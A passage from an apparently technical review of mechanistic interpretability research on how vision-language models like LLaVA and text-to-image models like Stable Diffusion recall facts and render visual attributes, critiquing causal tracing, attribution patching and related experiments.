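Eleven of the 14 models did worse with the picture. The four LLaVA models lost more than a third of their backbones' accuracy. Some of the other gaps are small, and with 1,000 questions, a difference of two or three points, as in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, could be chance. Gemma-3 and GPT-4o were trained on images and text together and have no separate text-only backbone, so their rows apparently show the same model tested with a name and with a picture.

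Some of the 11-point gap in the LLaVA-1.5-7B row could come from differences in text training. Venhoff and colleagues compare the model with Llama-2-7B-chat, but Basu and colleagues report that LLaVA-7B's backbone is Vicuna, a different fine-tuned version of LLaMA.

Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, avoided this problem by giving the same model both versions of each question. LLaVA-1.5-7B could name 925 of the people, landmarks, paintings and logos in their dataset. It correctly answered 45.3% of questions about them when given the name and 27.6% when given the picture, a gap that doesn't depend on which backbone is the right comparison. When asked for the subject's spouse or parent, the model often gave the subject's own name, as if it had stopped after identifying the subject.

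### Estimating restoration with a gradient

Venhoff and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap by tracing five vision-language models and their backbones. Three were LLaVA-type models with large gaps (LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and LLaVA-MORE-8B), and two had small or no gaps (Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B).

Restoring activations one at a time takes a lot of compute when the input contains an image. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 576 visual tokens and 32 layers, so restoring each MLP and attention output at each visual token would take 576 × 32 × 2 = 36,864 runs per question. The researchers used attribution patching, an estimate that requires less compute. Nanda introduced it in *Attribution Patching* as a fast way to find activations worth testing properly.

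The method computes the gradient of the output measure with respect to each activation in the corrupted run. The gradient gives the effect of a very small change to that activation. Multiplying it by the full difference between the clean and corrupted values gives an estimate of what restoration would do:

estimated effect = gradient · (clean activation − corrupted activation)

Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every activation at once.

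For the corrupted run, Venhoff and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the tokens of the name in the backbone, or to the image tokens in the vision-language model. The noise was a multiple α of the standard deviation of those tokens' embeddings. They chose α separately for each model so that the KL divergence between the clean and corrupted predictions was close to 2. (KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical.) The chosen values ranged from 1 for LLaVA-1.5-7B to 6 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The score of a layer's output *H* at token *t* is then

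*a*(*t*) = | Σ_d *G*(*t*, *d*) (*H*_clean(*t*, *d*) − *H*_corrupted(*t*, *d*)) |

where *d* runs over the entries of the output vector and *G* is the gradient of the KL divergence. They averaged the scores over 100 questions that the model had answered correctly. Because the formula takes an absolute value, an activation that would push the prediction further from the clean one scores as highly as one that would bring it back.

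The more serious weakness is that the estimate assumes the output changes linearly between the corrupted and clean values, which can make an important site look inactive. Suppose the output follows the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and restoring an activation moves *x* from −6 to 2. The true effect is about 0.88, but the slope at −6 is only about 0.0025, so the estimate is 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02.

The size of this error varies a lot. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports only a weak correlation (R² = 0.27) between estimated and measured effects for connections between components. In GPT-2 small, Nanda found the estimate was good for attention heads and most layer outputs but bad for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. Nanda's explanation is that the approximation works for small changes, and an early layer's output is a large part of the residual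 stream at that point. This matters here because the disputed site is in the early layers.

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two ways the estimate misses important components. A component can feed into saturated attention, where the gradient is nearly zero, or its direct and indirect effects can almost cancel, so that a small error in either one brings the estimated total close to zero. They recommend testing the highest-scoring components with real patching, and patching random groups of the rest to check for important components among them.

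Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error comes from non-linear processing after the patched component. They propose a warning score,

|δᵀ*H*δ| / (2 |estimated effect|)

where δ is the difference between the two activations and *H* is here the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure. A score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. Venhoff and colleagues report no check of this kind on their traces.

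### The early site is missing in LLaVA

All the backbones showed both familiar sites: early MLP and attention layers at the name tokens, and middle to late layers at the end of the prompt. The three LLaVA-type models showed only the late site. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed both, with the early site at the image tokens.

This contrast partly resolves the concern about the gradient estimate, since the same method found an early site at image tokens in two models. Noise strength is also an unlikely explanation, because α was 2 for both Gemma-3-12B and LLaVA-1.5-13B. Still, the gradient estimate's error could be larger in LLaVA than in the other models, and only real restoration would rule that out. The traces also pool all the tokens of a name, so they can't show whether the last token matters most, as it did in GPT-2 XL.

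Venhoff and colleagues infer that Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5-VL use a similar pathway for pictures and names. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) made a finer comparison, testing Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2-VL-7B and Pixtral-12B on text and image versions of five tasks, including factual recall. The researchers used a more careful gradient method to find the attention heads and MLP neurons that mattered for each version. At the tokens holding the image or the equivalent text, the two sets had almost no members in common in any model. Swapping these sets between versions worked no better than using random components. Gemma-3 may therefore recall facts from pictures and names at a similar depth but with different neurons.

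### When the subject becomes readable

If LLaVA misses the early site because it recognises the subject too late, the subject's identity should be hard to decode from its early layers. Venhoff and colleagues tested this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a piece of information from a model's activations. They used 2,500 images from 50 ImageNet categories, each paired with a factual question, and trained one probe per layer to identify the category from the hidden states of the question tokens.

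In the three LLaVA-type models, probe accuracy was poor in the early layers and rose sharply between the middle and late ones. In Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5-VL, it was high throughout. The probes read the question tokens, so they show when information about the subject reaches those tokens, but the image tokens could contain it earlier. The researchers also averaged the hidden states over the whole question, which could hide information held by only one or two tokens.

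Cohen and colleagues tested the image tokens without noise or gradients. They asked LLaVA to name the subject of one picture and, at a chosen layer, replaced the hidden states of all its image tokens with those from a picture of something else. LLaVA-1.5-7B named the second subject when they made the replacement before about layer 20, and the first subject when they made it later. The switch came at about layer 17 in one version of LLaVA-MORE and layer 24 in another. So the information that determines the name is still leaving the image tokens well past the middle of a 32-layer network.

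Cohen and colleagues suggest that this leaves LLaVA too few layers to look up a fact. If so, a deeper network should help, and the gap was smaller in a 34-billion-parameter LLaVA (12 points) than in the 7-billion-parameter model (18 points), although the two models also differ in backbone and training. Venhoff and colleagues propose, more specifically, that the layers that store the fact come before the point where the model has recognised the subject. In that case, giving LLaVA the output its early layers failed to produce should help even if the depth stays the same.

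### Putting the backbone's outputs into LLaVA

Venhoff and colleagues tried that. For each LLaVA-type model, they chose 100 questions that the backbone answered correctly from the name but the vision-language model answered wrongly from the picture. They saved the backbone's early MLP outputs at the tokens of the name and inserted them into the vision-language model as it processed the picture.

The prompt with the picture has no tokens for the name, so the researchers had to choose where to insert the outputs. They used gradients to estimate how far an insertion at each possible starting position would shift the model towards the backbone's answer, and picked the position with the largest estimated shift. This corrected 35% of the wrong answers on average, compared with 16% when they inserted the same outputs at random positions.

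The result shows that LLaVA can use early MLP outputs from its backbone, but the difference between 35% and 16% overstates the evidence for a missing recall step. The method chose positions by their predicted effect on the backbone's answer, which was correct for all 100 questions, so it used information about the right answer that the random baseline lacked. The researchers also reported the best-performing range of layers for each model. Inserting the MLP outputs for a different subject, at positions chosen in the same way, would show how much of the gain comes from the selection.

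Even a clean result would not show what the inserted outputs contain. They could contain the fact itself ("Argentina"), or only the glacier's identity in the form a written name would produce, with later layers still recalling the fact. Either would correct the answer. Recovery fell when the researchers inserted outputs from a wider range of layers. That fits their view that the early layers matter most, although a wider insertion also disturbs more of the model's own processing.

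### Back-patching and its exception

If LLaVA recognises the subject only in later layers, another remedy is back-patching. This method runs the model once, saves the hidden states of the image tokens in later layers, and inserts them into earlier layers in a second run. The early layers can then process a more developed representation of the image.

Venhoff and colleagues used back-patching as a baseline and found that it corrected only 13% of the wrong answers, slightly fewer than inserting the backbone's outputs at random did. For the two smaller models, they copied layers 6–16 into layers 1–11. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, they copied layers 27–37 into layers 13–23. Those layers come after the early layers in question, so the result for that model is weak evidence for or against the two-hop explanation.

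Nikankin and colleagues searched much more widely. They tried source layers throughout the upper half of each network and destinations throughout the lower half, and kept the best combination for each model and task. Averaged over their five tasks, back-patching raised accuracy on images by 4.6 points and closed about 32% of the gap with text. For factual recall it did far less:

| Model | Accuracy from the name | Accuracy from the picture | Gain from back-patching |
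|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 73.5% | 68.1% | 0.3 points |
| Pixtral-12B | 83.4% | 45.0% | 2.4 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 80.7% | 66.5% | 1.8 points |

These gains close between 6% and 13% of the gap. Nikankin and colleagues also applied back-patching to the text prompts, where the tokens are already in textual form, to see whether the gains came from extra computation alone. In most settings, back-patching helped more with images than with text. The exception was factual recall in Qwen2-VL and Gemma-3, where it helped more with text for over half of the layer combinations.

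Recognition failures may explain part of this exception. Gemma-3-12B has a 14-point gap here but none in the benchmark by Venhoff and colleagues, and Pixtral-12B has a 38-point gap here but only a five-point gap in that benchmark. Venhoff and colleagues tested only subjects that the model had named correctly, while Nikankin and colleagues describe no such filter. If a model can't recognise a musician, moving its late image representations to earlier layers won't supply the name.

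That can't explain the poor result in LLaVA, where the filter did apply. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that identifying a subject may need better processing at the question tokens. If LLaVA finishes recognising the glacier at those tokens, back-patching only the image tokens would leave out that step. Back-patching the question tokens as well would test this.

### Writing the name before answering

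A model can also give its early layers another chance to process a subject by writing out the subject's name. Once written, a name such as "Perito Moreno Glacier" is ordinary text, and its tokens pass through every layer from the beginning. Venhoff and colleagues repeated their benchmark with a prompt that told the vision-language models to describe the image, identify the subject and summarise what they knew about it before answering. The prompt for the backbones asked for background knowledge and then the answer.

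LLaVA-1.5-13B improved from 28% to 37% while its backbone gained one point, which halved the gap between them. Pixtral-12B rose from 36% to 48% and overtook its backbone, which reached 45%. LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 19% to 18%, and the researchers report that its answers often became less structured.

These gains are consistent with the two-hop explanation, but also with others. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved by 15 points, as much as any model in the benchmark, while its backbone improved by only five. Yet the vision-language model already had an early site and almost no gap to close, so describing a picture in words must do more than send the name back through the early layers.

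### Conflicts between what a model sees and what it knows

Two studies from 2026 examine how pictures and stored knowledge interact, although neither traces the recall of a fact about a pictured subject.

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) gave five models pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry. They asked either what colour the strawberry was in the picture or what colour strawberries usually are. When the usual colour differed from the one in the picture, the models' accuracy on the second question fell to between 18% and 56%, because they often answered with the colour in the picture.

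In cases where a model answered both questions correctly, the researchers swapped activations between the two at the last token. A small group of attention heads, mostly in the second half of the network, had the largest effects. Disabling the heads that promoted the switch between answers changed 68–96% of the answers that relied on stored knowledge, but at most 7.5% of those that relied on the picture. MLP layers had weaker and less consistent effects.

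This result concerns the late site. The question contains the word "strawberry", so the model could recall "red" at that word in the early layers, as a text-only model would. Lietzow and colleagues intervened only at the last token and acknowledge that they may underestimate the role of earlier tokens. The attention heads they identified seem to control whether the model uses a recalled colour, but the experiment does not show where the model recalls it.

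Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues argue in *Process then Retrieve* (2026) that models process the text first and use the image only near the end. In PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers, the hidden states of image tokens changed little from layer to layer until about layer 11. Copying these states from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17 had almost no effect on the output, whereas doing the same with text tokens changed it drastically.

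Another possible explanation for the small effect is that the rest of the model has already received the necessary information from the image tokens by layer 15, so changing them would make no difference. Cohen and colleagues saw this in LLaVA, where replacing the image tokens after about layer 20 no longer changed the name. Shanbhag and colleagues prompted for captions and object counts, so their results can't locate factual recall under either explanation.

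### Does LLaVA recall facts in layers 1–4?

The traces by Basu and colleagues and by Venhoff and colleagues seem to contradict each other, but they measured different things:

| | Basu and colleagues | Venhoff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Different words for the phrase that refers to the picture | Noise on the image tokens |
| Left intact | The picture | The question |
| Method | Real restoration of one or more layers | Gradient estimate for each layer |
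| Output measure | Probability of the right answer | KL divergence from the clean prediction |
| Site found in LLaVA | MLP layers 1–4 at the referring phrase | Middle to late layers at the end of the prompt |

The choice of corruption could produce this disagreement by itself. When noise is added to the image, the words "this building" are the same in the clean and corrupted runs. If little information about the particular building has reached those words by layer 4, their early activations barely differ between the runs. Attribution patching multiplies by that difference, so it gives the early layers a score near zero whatever they do with the phrase. When "Taj Mahal" replaces "this building", the same activations differ a lot. Both maps could therefore be accurate if the early layers only interpret the phrase.

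Venhoff and colleagues found a late site using noise and a gradient estimate, which can rank layers even when no single restoration would bring back the answer. Their result therefore doesn't conflict with the failure of noise in the experiments by Basu and colleagues.

The claim that LLaVA *retrieves the fact* in layers 1–4 is much harder to reconcile with the other evidence. The probes could barely decode the subject from the question tokens in early layers. If the model had identified the building by layer 4, replacing the image tokens at layer 15 should not change the name it gives, but in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues it did. The prompts in that experiment asked for names, and results might differ for questions about stored facts. Still, the early layers at "this building" probably only interpret the phrase.

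The evidence that LLaVA skips its backbone's early recall site is weaker, because it depends on a gradient estimate in the layers where that estimate is least reliable and on an insertion test with an uneven baseline. The evidence also doesn't show where LLaVA recalls the facts it does get right. The late site could contain a second copy of the fact or pass on a fact recalled at tokens the trace missed.

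An experiment that swaps the image and actually restores activations would address both disputes. The clean run would pair a photo of the Space Needle with the question "Which city is this building in?", and the corrupted run would pair the same question with a photo of the Colosseum. The experimenter would then restore windows of MLP outputs, first at "this building" and then at all the image tokens together, and measure the logit difference between "Seattle" and "Rome".

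Restoring layers 1–4 at the phrase should bring back "Seattle" despite the photo of the Colosseum if those layers recall the fact, and should do almost nothing if they only interpret the phrase. An effect in early layers at the image tokens would mean the gradient estimate had missed LLaVA's early site. Gemma-3-12B should show such an effect if Venhoff and colleagues are right, so running the same test on that model would show whether the method can detect one.

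## Stable Diffusion: tracing the network that produces the image

Text-to-image generators turn a written prompt into a picture, so there is no right answer whose probability an experimenter could measure. They also run the same network many times to make one image. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted causal tracing to Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator. (Samyadeep Basu later led the LLaVA study that replaced words in the question.)

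Their trace pointed to components throughout the network that produces the image, with different ones for objects, styles, colours and actions. They concluded that this network's visual knowledge is distributed, unlike the factual knowledge in GPT-style models. That conclusion is less secure than the trace results, because restoring a layer's activations can bring back parts of a half-finished picture, whatever the layer's weights contain.

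### From noise to a picture

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training, its developers mix a real image *x*₀ with random noise ε:

*x*ₜ = √αₜ *x*₀ + √(1 − αₜ) ε

The value αₜ shrinks as the step number *t* rises, so the mixture contains less image and more noise. At αₜ = 0.64, for example, it is 0.8 times the image plus 0.6 times the noise. The network receives the mixture, the step number and a caption, and learns to predict the noise ε. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, predicts the noise in it, removes some of the predicted noise, and repeats this on the slightly cleaner result.

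Running diffusion on full-size images takes a lot of compute. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, ran it on a compressed version of the image instead, and Stable Diffusion is built on their design. After the last step, a separate network, the decoder, turns the compressed result into pixels. A text encoder turns the prompt into one vector per token. Stable Diffusion's text encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

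At every step, the model makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference between them:

ε̂ = ε(prompt) + *w* [ε(prompt) − ε(empty)]

*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced classifier-free guidance as a way to trade variety for image quality. The method starts with the network's prediction with the prompt, subtracts its prediction without the prompt, and adds *w* times that difference to the prediction with the prompt, where *w* is the guidance strength. If one entry of the prediction is 3 with the prompt and 1 without it, a *w* of 2 changes it to 3 + 2 × (3 − 1) = 7. One network can make both predictions because its developers randomly drop the caption from some training examples.

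### Seventy layers in three groups of blocks

Stable Diffusion uses a UNet to predict the noise. The UNet's down blocks process the picture at lower and lower resolution, a middle block works at the lowest resolution, and the up blocks return to the original size. Skip connections carry the outputs of the down blocks directly to up blocks of the same resolution, so fine detail doesn't have to pass through the middle block.

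Residual blocks combine neighbouring positions of the picture and add the result to their input. Self-attention and feed-forward (MLP) layers work much as they do in a language model, with positions in the picture in place of tokens. Cross-attention brings in the prompt:

softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

The prompt enters the UNet only through cross-attention. The queries *Q* come from the picture, and the keys *K* and values *V* come from the prompt vectors, so each position in the picture receives a weighted mix of information about the words.

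Basu and colleagues used version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion and traced 70 layers of its UNet:

| Type of layer | Down blocks | Middle block | Up blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 8 | 2 | 12 | 22 |
| Self-attention | 6 | 1 | 9 | 16 |
| Cross-attention | 6 | 1 | 9 | 16 |
| Feed-forward | 6 | 1 | 9 | 16 |
| All | 26 | 5 | 39 | 70 |

### Adding noise to "Van Gogh"

The experiment uses the usual three runs. In the clean run, the model receives a prompt such as "airplane in the style of Van Gogh" and produces a matching image. In the corrupted run, the experimenters add Gaussian noise to the word embeddings of "Van Gogh" before the text encoder processes them, and the style disappears from the image. In the restored run, they keep the corrupted embeddings but replace the output of one UNet layer with its output from the clean run at every denoising step.

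Each restoration in Stable Diffusion replaces a layer's whole output, at every position in the picture and every denoising step. This is far more than Meng and colleagues replaced in GPT-2 XL, where they restored activations at one token during one pass through the network. However, the Stable Diffusion experiments restored only one layer at a time, whereas Meng and colleagues needed a window of ten to see a clear effect from MLP layers.

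Basu and colleagues wrote prompts from templates for four kinds of visual attribute:

| Attribute | How they made the prompts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 24 objects in 7 locations ("A photo of a vase in a room") | 168 |
| Style | 80 objects in 7 artistic styles | 560 |
| Colour | 80 objects in 7 colours | 560 |
| Action | 14 animals eating, running, sitting or sprinting | 56 |

The list of 24 objects contains "tv" twice, so only 161 of the object prompts are distinct. The researchers also wrote prompts about viewpoints and numbers of objects but left them out of the main analysis, because Stable Diffusion often gets these details wrong even in the clean run.

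### Scoring an image with CLIP

To measure whether an image fits its prompt, the researchers used the CLIP score. CLIP turns the image and the caption into one vector each, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two, which is higher when the vectors point in more similar directions. The indirect effect of a layer is then

CLIP score of the restored image − CLIP score of the corrupted image

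with both images compared to the original, undamaged caption. The first version of the paper takes the absolute value of this difference, which would also give a high effect to a layer that made the image worse.

The researchers dropped the subtraction and used only the restored image's score. They argue that the corrupted image is the same whichever layer they restore, so subtracting its score can't change the order of the layers. That is correct for a single prompt and for averages over the same set of prompts. But the restored image's score alone doesn't show how much the restoration raised it. Suppose two restored images both score 0.28, while their corrupted versions scored 0.22 and 0.27. The first restoration gained 0.06 and the second only 0.01, yet both layers look equally important. This can easily happen when noise on one word leaves most of the caption intact, as with "vase" in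 "A photo of a vase in a room".

The researchers also needed a cut-off between layers that restore the attribute and layers that don't. In the published version of the paper, Basu and colleagues explain that the CLIP scores of faithful and unfaithful images differ only slightly, so they set the cut-off with the help of human ratings:

1. For each attribute, people looked at restored images for ten prompts and judged whether each image was faithful to the caption.
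2. The researchers kept the layers that passed this test for all ten prompts.
3. They averaged each of these layers' CLIP scores over the ten prompts.
4. The lowest of these averages became the threshold for that attribute.

If three layers passed with averages of 0.31, 0.29 and 0.28, the threshold would be 0.28. The researchers then applied this threshold to the full set of prompts and called every layer that scored above it a causal state.

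This threshold is set so that it admits every layer that people approved for all ten prompts. It may also admit some layers that people rejected, when good and bad images have similar scores. Such false positives would make the causal states look more widespread than they are. Each attribute also has its own threshold, so small differences in score could make a layer count as causal for style but not for colour. The researchers provide sample images for their main examples, which support the results for those layers but not the overall count.

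### Causal states across the whole UNet

Basu and colleagues found causal states in all three parts of the UNet, most densely in the up blocks. These are some of the layers they describe in the paper and that Basu, in *Interpretable Generative AI*, a set of slides about the work, discusses further:

| Layer | Restored | Did not restore |
|---|---|---|
| First self-attention layer | Style | Objects, colour, action |
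| Cross-attention in the middle block | Action | Objects, style, colour |
| A residual block in the second down block | All four attributes | – |
| A feed-forward layer in the second down block | Colour | – |
| Feed-forward layer in the middle block | – | Colour, in most cases |
| First cross-attention layer | – | Objects |
| A cross-attention layer in the third down block | – | Style, action |

Cross-attention layers mostly had no causal role, apart from the one in the middle block. This surprised the researchers, since earlier work on interpreting and editing diffusion models had concentrated on cross-attention. They concluded that much of the model's visual knowledge lies in the residual blocks and self-attention layers. In the text encoder, by contrast, a single layer was causal for every attribute.

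The greater density in the up blocks is weak evidence about where knowledge is stored. These blocks contain 39 of the 70 layers, so an even spread would also put the most causal states there. They are also closest to the output, so fewer cross-attention layers remain after a restoration to bring the damaged prompt back in. The same problem may explain why Palit and colleagues found an effect only in BLIP's last layers.

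### Why restoring cross-attention does so little

Restoring one cross-attention layer is rarely enough, because the other 15 still receive the damaged prompt. The result can't mean that these layers carry little information about the prompt, since the prompt reaches the UNet only through them. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024), a follow-up by the same group, intervened on several cross-attention layers together and found that a few of them control style.

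The comparison with residual blocks may also be uneven. In common implementations of the UNet, a residual block's output includes its input, while the output of an attention or feed-forward layer is only the term that the network adds next. If Basu and colleagues copied these outputs unchanged, restoring a residual block would also restore the contributions of all earlier layers, much like restoring a hidden state in a language model, while restoring a cross-attention layer would restore only that layer's contribution. This difference alone could make residual blocks appear to store knowledge and cross-attention appear unimportant. The paper doesn't discuss it, and a fairer test would compare only the terms that each layer adds.

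### What does a restored layer bring back?

The repeated denoising steps cause the most serious difficulty. In a language model, the clean activation at "Space Needle" can contain only what the network has computed from the prompt, but a UNet layer's input also includes the partly denoised image. Basu's slides describe storing every layer's activations during the clean run, so the values copied at a late step were computed from an image that already has Van Gogh's brushstrokes. Copying them into the corrupted run could transfer the brushstrokes themselves.

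For the first self-attention layer, this explanation follows almost directly from the architecture, though it is an inference that the researchers don't test. The layer comes before the first cross-attention layer, so the prompt can't influence it within a single pass through the UNet. At the first denoising step, its output depends only on the starting noise. If the clean and corrupted runs begin with the same noise, as a fair comparison requires, restoring this layer at that step changes nothing. Its effect on style must then come entirely from later steps, when the clean picture already shows the style that the rest of the network has added. The layer carries information about style, but the trace isn't evidence that its weights store what a Van Gogh looks like.

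Guidance is another way for picture content to enter the restored run. Basu and colleagues' formula for that run puts the restored layer into both predictions, including the one with the empty prompt. The empty-prompt prediction uses no words in either the clean or the corrupted run, so a layer's clean and corrupted values can differ there only because the two pictures differ. From the second step on, this part of the restoration therefore transfers only picture content.

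The researchers' own test supports the same conclusion. They replaced all the prompt vectors with Gaussian noise in every cross-attention layer after the restored one. Restoring the residual block from the second down block still brought the right objects back, while restoring randomly chosen non-causal layers did not. They conclude that an active causal state can bypass the prompt completely, and describe such activations as signatures of visual attributes.

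If a vase appears even though the later layers receive no usable description of one, the restored activation probably contains the vase, or at least a rough version of it. It can't be acting only as a cue that helps later layers follow the prompt. But "completely" may be slightly too strong. In the standard layout, three of the 16 cross-attention layers come before this block, and the paper mentions adding noise only in the later ones. If the first three received the real prompt, skip connections could carry some of its influence around the restored block. The paper also illustrates this test with selected examples, so it's hard to judge how often it works.

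In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) provide separate evidence that self-attention carries picture content. They gave Stable Diffusion v1.5 prompts that leave an attribute unspecified, such as the person's gender in "a photo of a person", so the choice must come from the starting noise. They then trained linear probes to predict from the activations whether the finished image would show a man or a woman. The probes were more accurate after self-attention layers than after cross-attention layers.

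They then used the probes to steer the model towards equal numbers of men and women. The discrepancy from an even split was 0.564 without steering, 0.365 with steering after cross-attention, and 0.085 with steering after self-attention in the same blocks. So self-attention outputs can contain and influence features of the image that the prompt didn't mention. Copying these outputs from a clean run will copy such features too.

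The relative influence of the prompt and the developing image also changes during generation. Zaleska and colleagues cite earlier work showing that cross-attention brings in information mainly during the first denoising steps. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in diffusion transformers, a newer type of image generator, also finds that computation shifts from being driven by the prompt to being driven by the image. A trace that restores a layer at every step and reports a single score combines these two phases.

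None of this rules out stored knowledge in the causal layers. A residual block in the middle of the UNet responds to both the prompt and the picture, and the trace doesn't separate the two contributions. An experimenter could separate them by changing where the clean values come from. At each step, the UNet would process the corrupted run's current picture twice, once with the damaged prompt and once with the intact one. The experimenter would then copy the chosen layer's output from the second pass into the first. Because both passes would start from the same picture, any effect of the copied output would come from the response to the prompt.

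In this version, the first self-attention layer would have no effect, because its output would be the same in both passes. If a residual block still restored the Van Gogh style, that would be much better evidence that the block, or the layers before it, turn the name into an appearance. A simpler check would be to compare each restored image from the existing experiment with the clean one. A vase of the same shape in the same place would suggest that the restoration had copied the picture, while a different vase would suggest that it had restored a more general instruction to draw one. Either vase would raise the CLIP score, which measures how well an image fits the caption.

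### A few weights in many layers

Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, studied weights instead of activations, looking for individual weights in Stable Diffusion 1.4 that help to produce a concept. They estimated the contribution of each weight as

weight × gradient of *J* with respect to that weight

where *J* measures how far the network's prediction for the concept, such as "parachute", differs from its prediction for an empty prompt. As in attribution patching, the gradient stands in for the real intervention, which here would be setting the weight to zero.

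Nguyen and colleagues then set the highest-scoring weights to zero, about 0.1% of the UNet weights they examined. Before the removal, a separate image classifier recognised a parachute in 96.2% of the images generated from that prompt. Afterwards, it did so in 2.0%. Its accuracy on nine other kinds of object fell from 76.2% to 68.9%, so the removal also affected other objects, but far less. They conclude that knowledge is localised in a small number of weights and present this as a revision of the view that knowledge is distributed.

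The two findings can both be true, because a concept can depend on a tiny fraction of the weights in each layer and still depend on many layers. Nguyen and colleagues limited how many weights they could remove from each row of each layer's weight matrix, which forced the selection to spread over many layers. Even 0.1% of the weights in a network of this size is hundreds of thousands of weights.

Removing these weights also shows that the model needs them to draw a parachute from an ordinary prompt, but not that they store its appearance. When the researchers attacked the edited model with prompts optimised to bring parachutes back, they returned in 46% or 56% of cases, depending on the attack. Some of what the model needs to draw a parachute must therefore remain elsewhere.

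They also found weights with the opposite effect. Stable Diffusion draws cassette players badly, and the classifier recognised only 7.2% of them. Setting some negatively scored weights to zero raised this to 27.6%. The trace by Basu and colleagues could not find components that suppress a concept, because they looked only for layers whose restoration produced a faithful image.

### Knowing a style and knowing a fact

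Basu and colleagues contrast this spread-out result with that of Meng and colleagues, who traced knowledge to middle MLP layers, but the two experiments test different kinds of knowledge. In the GPT-2 XL experiment, the prompt names a subject and the model has to supply an answer that isn't in the prompt. The prompt "airplane in the style of Van Gogh" already names everything the image should show. The model has to turn those words into colours and brushstrokes, and many different images would be correct.

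In GPT-2 XL, noise on the subject hides what the question is about, and restoring activations shows where the model has enough information to answer. In Stable Diffusion, noise on "Van Gogh" instead removes the instruction to paint in that style. A restored activation can bring the style back by carrying that instruction, the model's general idea of Van Gogh's work, or the texture of one particular picture. Only the general idea resembles a stored fact. For a prompt like "a blue car", it is hard to say what fact the model would recall.

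Styles also have less definite boundaries than facts. Nguyen and colleagues found that removing weights associated with Rembrandt could also change images in the style of Caravaggio, and they suggest that the two styles share some weights. Rendering a style involves colour, texture and composition at several resolutions, so it probably involves many parts of a UNet even if the model retrieves the meaning of "Van Gogh" in one place.

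A closer comparison would use prompts that don't name what the image should show. Given "The tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built in Paris", for instance, the model must identify the Eiffel Tower before drawing it. An experimenter could corrupt "Gustave Eiffel" by swapping in another builder and check which tower appears. But the text encoder might identify the tower before the UNet receives the prompt, so the trace would need to cover both networks.

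## Stable Diffusion: tracing and editing the text encoder

Stable Diffusion's text encoder runs once, before the first denoising step, and receives no part of the image. Restoring its activations therefore can't copy parts of a partly generated image into the result, which was the main problem with tracing the UNet. Basu and colleagues traced the text encoder and found a single causal state, in its first layer, for all four kinds of visual attribute. They also changed the generated images by editing that layer. But other researchers edited the same encoder successfully at every layer they tried, so the first layer may be where the words enter the network rather than where the network stores their meaning.

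### How CLIP reads a prompt

The text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer and an MLP layer. Its architecture resembles GPT-2's, and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. But CLIP's developers trained it differently, together with an image encoder, so that a caption and its image get similar vectors and mismatched pairs get dissimilar ones. The vector for the whole caption comes from a token that marks the end of the text, because that token can attend to every word.

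CLIP's text encoder processes each word without access to later words, although matching captions to images does not require this restriction. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, explains that the developers wanted to be able to start from a pre-trained language model or add next-word prediction later.

The UNet receives every token's final vector, including those of the filler tokens that pad each prompt to a fixed length. In CLIP, these filler tokens attend to the prompt, so they also carry information about it, as *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) points out. Adding noise to "Van Gogh" therefore affects the vectors for those words and every position after them.

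### One causal state

Basu and colleagues used the same noise, captions and CLIP score as in their UNet trace, but restored the output of one of the text encoder's 24 layers at one token. They then ran the remaining layers and generated an image from the resulting vectors.

For objects, styles, colours and actions, only restoring the first self-attention layer at the last subject token brought back images that fit the caption. In the sample images, restoring self-attention layers 4 and 5 (counting from 0) mostly failed.

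The researchers repeated the test on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a larger CLIP text encoder. The first self-attention layer again restored the attribute, while self-attention layers 3 and 9 did not. They support this second result with sample images but give no scores for the full set of captions. The single state seems specific to these early versions, since *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* reports that tracing found no such location in SD-XL or DeepFloyd.

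This site is at the same token position as the early site in language models, but it is an attention layer at the very start of the network rather than an MLP layer further up.

Even the match in position is weaker than it looks, because the damaged part of the captions about objects, colours and actions is nearly always a single word, such as "vase" or "running", so there is usually no other subject token to compare it with. Only names such as "Leonardo da Vinci", which occur only in the style captions, can show that the last token matters more than the others. Without this limitation, CLIP could have provided a good test of Sharma and colleagues' explanation for recall at the last subject token, because it processes text from left to right without predicting anything.

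### Recalling a style or reading its name

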